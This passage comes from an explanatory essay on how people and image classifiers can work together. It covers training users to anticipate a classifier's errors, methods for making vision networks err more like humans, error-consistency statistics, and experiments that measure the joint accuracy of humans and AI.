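But the second study is weak evidence that people learned the machine's error boundary. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group to show how much people would have changed their answers anyway. Participants could also answer that they were uncertain, and if the scoring counted this as wrong, they could have improved just by choosing that option less often. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a trial run with online workers had produced few answers that the researchers trusted.

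The results by subject were very uneven.

| Questions | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that matched no lesson | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects in which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't match them. The improvement on questions that matched no lesson is harder to interpret. People may have reasoned that the AI was safe wherever no lesson warned against it, or they may just have become more willing to use it.

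A course should therefore have users practise deciding whether a description applies, as well as what to do when it does. In the 2023 course, each lesson's image gallery shows only cases that belong to the group. Near misses, such as a slightly faded page that the classifier reads correctly, would show users where the warning stops applying.

### Lessons about rare errors

How much users can usefully learn about a classifier's errors depends on how concentrated the errors are. If a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 images and 15 of them fall in a recognisable group of 30 images, the group has a coverage of 30% (15 of the 50 errors) and an error ratio of 1.0 (15 errors to 15 correct classifications). A user who checks those 30 images will find all 15 errors, provided she can label the images correctly herself. If the same 15 errors are scattered among 200 faded pages, the error ratio is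 0.08 and she has to check about 13 pages for every error she finds.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm an error does. If a missed error does harm $C$, a check takes effort $c$ measured on the same scale, and checking always reveals the error, a group is worth checking when its error rate is above $c / C$. The better model in the earlier example was wrong on 10 of the group's 100 inputs, well below the cutoff Stringham and colleagues used. But the group would still be worth checking if $C$ were more than ten times $c$, as it easily could be in a hospital. Stringham and colleagues make a similar point about medical diagnosis, and add that developers of very accurate models may have to accept low error ratios to find any groups.

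Rare failures are also easy to forget. Someone who sees one image from a difficult group each week gets little practice applying the lesson, which is a reason to show a reminder when such an image appears, as Cabrera and colleagues did. The traffic-light study gave advice on each case for the same purpose, but this did not improve on the lessons alone. Users who take refresher lessons full of errors also need to know how often the machine is wrong in normal work.

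Some errors have no sign that a user could recognise in the image. For example, no lesson could teach a radiologist to see the traces of the scanner that influenced the hip-fracture networks. But lessons can use any information that users have, even if the classifier never receives it. The patient's record normally names the scanner, so a hospital could tell radiologists to take more care with images from scanners on which the classifier performs badly.

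The participants in these experiments were online workers, students and their friends, and none of the studies tested professionals on their own work. Results on the exam questions suggest that lessons help most when people can supply the right answer once they distrust the machine, as radiologists and archivists often can. But experienced professionals may already have firm habits about when to trust it. A hospital could find out how its own radiologists respond by giving half of them the lessons, testing both groups on new scans, and then giving the other half the lessons.

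## Making the machine use visual information as people do

Explanations and lessons don't change the classifier, so they can't prevent an error that no user could have recognised, such as a diagnosis based on traces of the scanner. Changing the classifier might prevent such errors. Developers have tried to make machine vision more like human vision by changing the training pictures, the labels, the parts of a picture that the network relies on, and the pictures it treats as similar.

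Most of these methods raise accuracy on some test, but a more accurate classifier does not necessarily make errors more like a person's. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the person was right on 750 and the machine on 800, and kappa was 0.29. Suppose new training corrects 50 of the machine's 200 errors. Kappa rises to 0.38 if the person had labelled all 50 of those images correctly, but falls to 0.08 if she had got them all wrong. The machine's accuracy is 85% either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing responses to individual images. The main tests of these methods mostly compare accuracies or the use of cues instead.

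### Restyled pictures

Networks can rely on texture because it predicts the label in their training pictures. In the 2019 study that introduced the cue-conflict test, Geirhos and colleagues removed this link by using a program to redraw every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur kept its outline and label, but brushstrokes replaced its fur. Any painting could be paired with any photograph, so the brushstrokes gave no clue to the label.

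To check that the restyled pictures required more than local texture, the researchers also trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one patch to another. On ordinary photographs, such a network ranked the correct label among its top five 70.0% of the time. On restyled pictures, it did so 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a normal ResNet-50.

Training on restyled pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how this training affected performance on ordinary photographs. The detection score, out of 100, measures how well a system built on the network locates and names objects in another collection of images.

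| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Restyled | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network with the strong shape bias lost 16 points of accuracy. The version that beat ordinary training had a final round of training on ordinary photographs, which can undo the shape bias. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a network trained on restyled images had a texture bias of 79.7% after further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network that gained accuracy was therefore probably not the one that used shape as people do.

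The network trained only on restyled pictures coped better with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, although it had seen none of them in training. Its accuracy on the distorted pictures came close to people's. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the network failed on the same pictures as people, and the error consistency measure did not exist until the following year.

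Restyling is cheap because it needs no new data from people. However, it suits only tasks in which texture is a distraction, so it would be a poor choice for aerial images.

### A simulated infancy

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of this development to set a training schedule for a neural network. Every training picture passes through three filters, whose strength depends on the network's simulated age, from birth to 25 years. The test pictures are always sharp.

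One filter blurs the picture. The width of the blur, in pixels, works out as

$$\sigma = \frac{w}{750\,x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the picture and $x$ is the sharpness of vision at that age, with 1 for normal adult vision (20/20). For a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur is 0.3 pixels at adult sharpness, which is hardly visible. At 20/600, a thirtieth of adult sharpness, it is 9 pixels. Another filter mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself, and the grey share shrinks with age. The filter for contrast treats the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes those that are too weak for a child of that age to see.

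The researchers trained networks with each combination of filters. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Blur, which earlier work had concentrated on, raised it to 0.41 alone and 0.44 with colour. Contrast alone raised it to 0.73, and all three filters together raised it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the strong patterns in a picture mostly carry its overall structure, while the weak ones carry texture. If so, the method has more in common with restyling than the comparison with infants suggests, since both work largely by withholding texture.

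The order of the schedule also mattered. When the program applied the same filter settings in random order, the network's shape bias was markedly lower after the first 20 simulated months. A developer who just adds blurred and faint pictures to the training set should therefore expect a smaller effect.

The method's effect on accuracy depends on the length of the simulated infancy. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the ordinary ResNet-50 was right 63.0% of the time. In the version with the shortest infancy, each pass through the training pictures stood for four months, and the network had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias rose to 0.83, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower than the ordinary network's. At one month per pass, shape bias was 0.90, within the range for people.

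A test with hidden shapes gives a better idea of what these networks learned. Its pictures show natural scenes whose parts together form an abstract shape. People see the shape without effort, while networks tend to name the scene.

| Network | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, restyled pictures | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, shortest infancy | 16.4% |
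| ResNet-50, longest infancy | 36.2% |
| CLIP (two versions) | 15.5% and 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

The version that kept its accuracy was no better at this than CLIP. Only the network with the longest infancy showed a large gain, and it still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes. The restyled network did poorly despite its high shape bias, which is further evidence that the cue-conflict test can overstate how well a network uses shape. The chat models in the table are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

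Lu and colleagues also compared the two-month version with 20 people on increasingly blurred pictures, and its accuracy fell at about the same rate as theirs. At the strongest settings of noise, blur and bad weather, the two-month version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. These results show that the network became more robust, but not that it failed on the same blurred pictures as people. Many of the shape-bias figures come from a single trained network per version, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

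*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that learn from video without labels. Its schedule covers colour, sharpness and the smooth motion that infants see over short periods. It also reports better resistance to distorted pictures, so the benefit is not limited to networks that learn from labelled photographs.

### The spread of human labels

Training normally uses one correct label per picture, even when people disagree about what the picture shows. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used this disagreement in training. They collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for 10,000 photographs, or about 51 labels per photograph. The photographs were 32 by 32 pixels and covered ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck.

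The network then learns to reproduce the shares of people who chose each label. Training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_c p_{\text{people}}(c)\,\ln p_{\text{machine}}(c)$$

where $p_{\text{people}}(c)$ is the share of people who chose category $c$ and $p_{\text{machine}}(c)$ is the network's share for it. With a single correct label, $p_{\text{people}}$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, which gives the usual training objective.

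Suppose 70% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog. The table compares three possible answers from the network.

| Network's shares | Loss with the single label "cat" | Loss with people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 98%, dog 1%, truck 1% | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Cat 70%, dog 28%, truck 2% | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cat 70%, dog 2%, truck 28% | 0.36 | 1.42 |

The single label rewards near-certainty and counts a dog and a truck as equally bad alternatives. People's labels favour the network whose uncertainty matches that of people. They heavily penalise the very confident network, because it assigns almost no probability to an answer that nearly a third of people gave.

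Peterson and colleagues measured the effect by calculating the same loss on pictures they had held back. After extra training on single labels, the network VGG scored 0.54 against people's labels. After training on people's labels, it scored 0.34, which is closer to human. Training on labels that gave only the average confusion for each category, such as how often people mistake cats for dogs in general, brought the score to 0.42. More than half of this network's improvement therefore came from information about which categories people confuse, and the rest came from information about which pictures confuse them.

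Accuracy rose much less. In eight networks trained from scratch, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on pictures like those in training, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar pictures, such as zebras that the network had to label "horse". The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right, so low confidence became a better sign of an error.

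Of the methods discussed here, this one has the most direct evidence that a network's responses to individual pictures became more human. Specifically, the network's uncertainty became more like people's. Even so, a network can be as uncertain as people are between cat and dog and still choose the correct label where most people choose the wrong one. When it does make an error, it should more often give the same wrong label as people, though Peterson and colleagues did not test this with a measure like misclassification agreement.

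The researchers chose tiny pictures partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different things. The method is therefore most useful when the material is ambiguous. An archive that asks several archivists to label each page could keep all their labels instead of settling on one. It would not need to calculate what share of archivists chose each label, because training on one person's label, drawn at random each time the picture came up, worked about as well as training on the full set of shares.

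### The regions people find informative

A network can also learn which parts of a picture to use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from an online game called ClickMe. The player clicks to reveal parts of a picture bit by bit, and a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. Averaged over many players, the clicks form a map of the regions people consider most informative. The game produced such maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People tended to choose parts of the face for animals and the working part for tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

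The researchers compared these maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps of each picture and divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the human players. The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Half the networks scored no better than a single fixed map, the average of all the human ones, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

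Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for the gap between the two maps. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, the network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\|\,[M_i]_+ - [H_i]_+\,\big\|$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels. $M_i$ is the network's saliency map, which records how strongly its score responds to a small change in each pixel, and $H_i$ is the human map. The index $i$ runs over versions of the maps from detailed to coarse, so a network that marks roughly the right area gets some credit. The program rescales each map to an average of zero, and the plus sign means that it then sets negative values to zero, so the comparison between maps depends only on regions that are important to people or the network. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count relative to the labels.

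With this penalty, a vision transformer's similarity to the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4 points. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from other parts of the training. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet-50 and VGG16, trained the same way but without the penalty, only matched their published accuracy, but they describe no such check for the transformer.

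The training rewarded closer maps, so finding them is not surprising. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 199 people saw pictures with between 1% and 100% of the informative pixels visible, and had about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. Plotting accuracy against the share of visible pixels shows how efficiently an observer uses them to decide. The ordinary transformer was less efficient than people, while the harmonised one's curve was much closer to theirs, although nobody had trained it for this.

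The experiment compared average accuracy at each level, so it doesn't show that the network failed on the same pictures as people. A matching map also doesn't show which property of a region the network uses, such as its shape or colour. In ClickMe the partner was a network, VGG16, so players may have revealed what helped VGG16 rather than what they would have used themselves. This probably didn't distort the results much, since harmonised networks also came closer to maps from an older version of the game with two human players, though that version covered only 200 pictures.

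Matching the maps could also make them less useful as explanations. When a harmonised network makes an error, its map may still mark the region a user expects, and according to Yang and colleagues' theory, this would reassure the user.

### People's sense of similarity

In many of their odd errors, machines confuse things that people would never group together. One standard vision transformer represents pictures of lizards similarly to pictures of certain plants and fruits, because they share colours, textures or backgrounds. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to reorganise networks so that pictures people consider similar have similar representations.

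They began with odd-one-out judgements from THINGS, a database of object photographs. People see three objects and choose the one that doesn't belong. Someone who picks the fish from a dog, a cat and a fish has judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair. Similarity judgements are easy to collect this way because nobody has to give a number for how much a dog resembles a cat.

The researchers then fitted a teacher model to these judgements. They took the embeddings of SigLIP, a large image-and-text model, and learned a linear adjustment, $x' = Wx + b$, that shifts and stretches the space in which the pictures lie. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two pictures is the product of their adjusted embeddings, and the chance that the teacher picks $i$ and $j$ as the matching pair is

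$$P(ij) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the dog and the cat have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 1 with the fish, the teacher has a 58% chance of pairing the dog and the cat and a 21% chance of choosing each of the other two pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose $W$ and $b$ to bring these chances close to estimates of how people's answers divide, so the teacher learned where people are unsure as well as what they usually choose. It gave the human answer on 61.7% of new triplets. The highest expected score for any model was 66.7%, because people disagree.

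The researchers could now use the teacher in place of human judges. The program sorted the ImageNet training photographs into clusters of pictures that were similar according to the teacher, then repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, it recorded the teacher's three probabilities. The researchers could therefore use human judgements about 1,854 objects to label as many triplets as they wanted.

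Finally, they trained existing networks, the students, on these labels. They adjusted each student's weights until its similarities gave nearly the same three chances as the teacher's. They also penalized moving the weights far from their original values, so that the student kept most of what it had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels. The table shows the share of triplets on which the networks chose the same picture as most people, which would be 33% by guessing.

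| Comparison | Before | After | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The greatest gains were in comparisons between broad categories, where one standard classifier had been barely better than chance. Networks trained to name objects had already done well at category boundaries, because their training labels mark those boundaries. A network can score above the human figure without being more humanlike than people, because the test counts the majority's choice as correct and individuals depart from the majority more often than a network that has learned the average.

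The students also became better at classification. When they learned new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. It also improved for every network, by up to 9.5 points, on a set of natural adversarial images. Since people do better on these images, many of the corrected errors were probably ones that people don't make. Such corrections raise kappa, as in the example of 1,000 images. The same probably applies to the gains that Lu and colleagues report on distorted pictures that people can still recognise. This evidence is indirect, because neither result shows whether people also make the remaining errors.

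Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the teacher's own knowledge rather than from human judgements, since SigLIP is a powerful model even without adjustment. But the human data clearly mattered for similarity. When an aligned network disagreed with a comparison network without the alignment, every participant agreed more often with the aligned one.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore context, although people may group a whale with a shark in one situation and with a cow in another. They add that human judgements vary between individuals and cultures, and contain errors that a technical system should not copy. A hospital or an archive would face another problem, because the judgements concern everyday objects. Radiologists, for example, would have to supply their own triplets before a network could learn which X-rays they consider alike.

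### Scale without imitation

This effort may be unnecessary if larger models become more human-like by themselves. In the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, larger training sets brought many networks' errors closer to human ones. CLIP came closest, although nobody had trained it to imitate human vision.

Fel and colleagues found the opposite. Among their 84 networks, those more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to have less human-like saliency maps. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, about the same as a network that was only 63% accurate. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) also concludes that as networks become larger and more accurate, their strategies diverge further from human ones.

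These findings conflict less than they seem. "Scale" can mean a larger network, a more accurate one or more varied training data. Most of the networks that Fel and colleagues tested had learned only from ImageNet, so their result mainly describes the effect of raising accuracy with the same million or so pictures. As the researchers suggest, a network can do that by exploiting shortcuts in the collection. The 2021 benchmark included networks trained on up to about a thousand times as much data, where a shortcut peculiar to ImageNet would be less useful. The two studies also measured different things, since a network can treat different pixels as important than people do and still fail on the same pictures.

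The commercial models of 2026 probably combine all these kinds of scale, and Athreya and Malladi report mixed results for them. A few reached the human ceiling on silhouettes, but none came close to people on odd-one-out judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues had similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on their triplets as the better image networks, but clearly worse than the students that had learned from the teacher. Scale seems to have helped more with recognising shapes than with judging similarity.

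Scale also gives the user no control. An organisation that rents a model can't tell whether the next version will err more or less like its staff, but a developer who trains on human labels or maps can at least aim for a particular kind of similarity. The two approaches can be combined, as when Muttenthaler and colleagues started from networks already trained on large collections. Fel and colleagues did not try their method on CLIP because of the cost, and they suspect that CLIP would need more human maps.

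### Similar answers from different processes

A network's answers may match people's for different reasons. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* to dispute the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. That claim rests partly on the networks' accuracy and their success in predicting human errors. Ordinary photographs contain many cues, so a network that uses one cue can predict the answers of people who use another. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test hypotheses by changing one factor at a time, instead of ranking models by how well they predict.

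*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example of such an experiment. A network seems to classify objects as well as people do until someone swaps their upper and lower parts. People then change their answer, but the network doesn't. It had learned the parts, which were enough to predict the label in training, while people had also learned how the parts fit together. The page quotes critics who blame the shortage of such tests on peer review, which they say rewards experiments that highlight similarities between networks and people.

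*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers. A group that includes Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist who compares networks with the brain, objects that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model and avoid the public benchmarks on which models compete. The lack of a better model is a fair point about which model scientists should use for now, but it does not answer their criticism, since the best available model can still work differently from people.

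In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann and his co-authors (2023) accept that current networks fail many psychological tests. For example, networks judge similarity differently from people, use local shape where people use the whole, and are less sensitive to the principles by which people group lines and dots into figures. But they expect this to change, writing that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". Their example is shape bias, which some newer networks have to about the same degree as people. Later findings about the cue-conflict test have weakened this example. Odd-one-out judgements may be a better one, though networks improved there because of human data, not scale.

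Slagter (2023) thinks there is a more basic problem in how networks process pictures. They typically start with no prior knowledge and work up from the pixels, whereas human perception is active and guided by what the person already knows and is trying to do. If she is right, better training pictures or labels will not be enough to make a network use visual information as people do.

The objection by Bowers and colleagues suggests judging methods that imitate people by measures that played no part in training. When developers train a network to match people on one measure, success on that measure is weak evidence of how the network works. The restyled network fails this test, because it had a high shape bias but could not find most hidden shapes. The harmonised transformer does better, because its decisions became more human as well as its maps. Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher had learned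 from people's disagreements but not from their response times, yet their aligned networks tended to be least certain about the triplets that took people longest. For comparisons between broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

A hospital or an archive needs to know whether errors that look human in a test will still look human on next year's pictures, even if it doesn't care whether its classifier is a good model of the human mind. They are less likely to if the machine reaches its answers differently from people. An archive can try a small version of the swapped-parts experiment. It could take a hundred letters that the classifier sorts correctly, move the signature to the top of each page and the address to the bottom, and have both the classifier and an archivist sort them again. If the archivist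 stops labeling them as normal letters and the classifier does not, the classifier has probably learned the parts of a letter without their arrangement, and is likely to misfile other documents that contain the same parts.

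## Testing whether people and machine decide better together

An archive mainly wants fewer misfiled pages after its staff and its classifier have both done their work. Lessons can teach archivists to predict the classifier's errors, and training the classifier differently can make its errors more like those people make, without reducing the number of misfiled pages. To find out whether a remedy reduces it, the archive has to count the errors in the final labels with and without that remedy.

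### Four conditions on the same cases

Suppose the archive is considering giving its archivists lessons about the classifier's errors. It takes 1,000 pages from the normal flow of work and has experts establish the correct label for each. The classifier labels every page alone. One group of archivists works without the classifier, another uses it, and a third uses it after taking the lessons. The archive should assign people to the groups at random, and nobody should label the same page in two conditions, because they may remember it.

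Comparing the two groups that use the classifier shows what the lessons add, but not whether combining staff and classifier makes sense. For that, the archive needs the accuracy of staff alone and of the classifier alone, because complementarity means being more accurate together than the better of the two alone. Doing better than unaided staff is not enough. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the machine is more accurate than people, they can improve simply by always accepting its answer, and then there is little reason to involve them unless ethics or the law requires it.

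In many experiments, people helped by a machine do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight in which explanations brought people closer to the machine's performance but not up to it. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the machine, which was right 87% of the time by itself.

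If the remedy is a new classifier, the archive has to test the old and new versions both alone and with staff. Otherwise it can't tell whether staff work better with the new version or the new version is just more accurate.

People who meet an error on every second page will probably check more carefully than people who meet one on every twentieth, so the test should have about the same error rate as normal work. At that rate, the archive would need about 6,700 labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 95% to 96%, even if every label counted as an independent observation. Adding errors reduces that number, and the archive can weight the results back to the normal rate, as with fidelity, if it assumes that people behave the same way at both rates. It could compare several remedies on a set with extra errors and then test the best one at the normal rate.

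### Foreseeing an error and correcting it

A user who foresees an error still has to find the right answer. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The user suspects 60 of its 100 errors and 90 of its correct answers, and she relabels all 150 of those images herself. If she corrects 30 of the errors and mislabels 20 of the images the classifier had right, 910 images end up with the correct label. If she knows the subject less well and corrects only 15 errors, while still mislabeling 20 images, the total is 895, which is lower than the classifier's score alone. She predicts the classifier's errors equally well in both cases, judging correctly whether it is right or wrong on 870 of the 1,000 images.

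The prediction task and the joint test therefore measure different things, and a remedy should be tested with both. If people get better at the prediction task but joint accuracy doesn't improve, as may have happened with the lessons about exam questions, it may help to send suspicious cases to a specialist. If joint accuracy improves without better predictions, the remedy may only have made people work more carefully, which the organisation could perhaps achieve more cheaply.

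### The cost of shared errors

A person can only correct the machine on items that she gets right herself. If the two have the same accuracy $a$ and an error consistency of $\kappa$, then

$$\text{both wrong} = (1-a)^2 + \kappa\,a(1-a), \qquad \text{exactly one wrong} = 2a(1-a)(1-\kappa)$$

The table gives the results for a person and a machine that are each 90% accurate.

| Error consistency | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Share of the machine's errors that the person gets right |
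|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 83.25% | 13.5% | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 9% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 87.75% | 4.5% | 7.75% | 22.5% |

Suppose an archive has an expert settle every disagreement between its staff and its classifier, and there are only two possible labels. With independent errors, the expert sees 180 pages in every 1,000, and 10 errors get through. At an error consistency of 0.5, she sees only 90 pages, but 55 errors get through. She catches fewer errors as the machine's errors become more human-like. With more than two labels, somewhat fewer errors get through, because a person and a machine that are both wrong may still give different labels.

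A machine that reached the human ceiling and was as accurate as a person would be only about as useful as a colleague for checking someone's work.

However, disagreement helps only if someone can tell who is right. If $q$ is the share of one-sided errors that the pair settles correctly, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a + 2a(1-a)(1-\kappa)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Settling disagreements by coin toss gives a $q$ of 0.5 and a joint accuracy of 90%, however different the errors are. With a $q$ of 0.7, the pair reaches 93.6% if their errors are independent and 91.8% if their error consistency is 0.5. The machine with more human-like errors could still be the better partner if those errors were easier to recognise, but it would need a $q$ of 0.9 just to match the 93.6%. If people settle disagreements correctly less than half the time, more disagreement lowers joint accuracy.

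### Combining labels by rule

An organisation can leave the choice to a formula if the person and the machine label each item separately. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. They had stored labels for each photograph from three people and thirteen classifiers. The people were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers between 84.5% and 90%.

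Liu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another but different mistakes from people. This was still true when they trained the classifiers on different people's labels or used different network designs. They don't report error consistency, but it can be calculated from their figures. One standard classifier was right on 84.96% of the photographs and one of the people on 81.88%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.82%, which gives an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.1. The kappa between that classifier and another classifier was about 0.56.

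The low kappa may exaggerate how differently people and machines see. Paid online workers labeled the photographs quickly, and some of their errors were probably careless clicks. Careless errors would also lower the agreement between people, which was weaker than the agreement between machines. But the cause doesn't matter much when combining answers, since a machine can correct a careless mistake as well as a perceptual one.

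To combine the labels, the researchers used the machine's answer if its confidence was above 0.6 and the person's otherwise. This raised the standard classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%, whereas adding the best choice of second classifier instead of a person raised it only to 87.3%. Adding one person raised the accuracy of all thirteen classifiers, by between 2.7 and 5.1 points, although every classifier was more accurate than the person. When only the person or the machine was wrong, the rule gave the correct label about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for always using the machine's answer.

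But adding other people might have helped more than adding the machine. A majority vote of the three people was right 91.0% of the time without any classifier. The researchers also chose the threshold by its accuracy on the test photographs, so the result looks slightly better than it would on new photographs.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used the person's confidence as well. In their experiment, 145 people sorted noisy photographs into sixteen categories and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks labelled the same photographs. The researchers assumed that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every label, and that these scores tend to be higher for the correct label. Their program used cases with known answers to estimate how informative each side's scores were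 and how strongly the two sides' scores were correlated. It then calculated the most probable label for each new photograph.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. (These are correlations between hidden scores, so they aren't comparable with kappa.) In a simplified form of the model, the strength of a combined judgment is

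$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Here $a_H$ and $a_M$ measure how well the person's and the machine's scores separate the correct label from the others, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores and $\rho$ is their correlation. If the two partners are equally good, combining their scores makes the judgment about 8% stronger than one partner's alone at a correlation of 0.7, and 20% stronger at 0.4. A machine is therefore a better partner for a person than an equally good colleague. By the same formula, it remains so if it has at least 79% of the colleague's strength.

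Steyvers and colleagues counted a person and a network as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This happened only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, the weakest network, often added less to a person's judgment than a second person did. A lower correlation between the person and the network would widen the range of accuracies at which the mixed pair wins, but the range would still be limited even if the correlation were zero.

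Confidence improved the results considerably, especially on difficult photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the mixed pair, averaged over the five networks.

| What the program used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the machine's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
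| All of these, plus each side's typical errors for each label | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The machine's confidence contributed more than people's, probably because the network scored all sixteen labels, while people rated only the one they chose. But asking staff how sure they are takes very little effort, and an organisation can do it without changing its classifier.

A confidence score helps decide between the machine's label and the person's only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration, which means answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is right on 80% of its images and reports 80% confidence for each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide when to use the person's label instead. The paper found datasets on which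 a model's confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of two-label decisions, includes both the correlation of errors and each side's ability to be more confident when right.

### When the person has the last word

Most organisations show the machine's answer to a person who then decides, instead of using a formula, so the person's judgment is no longer independent of the machine's. Bansal and colleagues tested this arrangement with beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. People judged whether each review was mostly positive or negative. The researchers chose items on which the machine was about as accurate as people, which left room for each to correct the other.

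About 100 people worked in each condition, and those judging reviews learned after every answer whether they were right. They also earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the machine. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the machine 84%. People who saw the machine's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, so the pair achieved complementarity, as it did on the other two tasks.

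Explanations did not improve on this. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the machine gave 88% accuracy on the beer reviews, not significantly different from 89%. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the machine's preferred answer led people to accept that answer more often, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person instead of a program did no better.

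On each set of 50 reviews, the machine made seven of its eight errors among the 25 on which it was least confident. The researchers therefore tried explaining both possible answers when its confidence was low and only its preferred answer when its confidence was high. People then disagreed with the machine more often when it was unsure, but the pair's accuracy did not rise significantly. Bansal and colleagues note that, to improve accuracy, people also had to answer correctly after disagreeing and still had to notice the machine's occasional confident error.

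The machine helped less with the book reviews, where few items were both hard for people and classified correctly by the machine. The paper attributes this to human and machine errors overlapping more. But it also says that most people got most of the machine's book-review errors right, which doesn't fit well with that explanation. People seem to have noticed how little the machine helped. About 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 11% of those answering the law school questions.

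The gains in these experiments are not typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. To make results on different tasks comparable, the paper used Hedges' $g$, which divides a difference in performance by its standard deviation.

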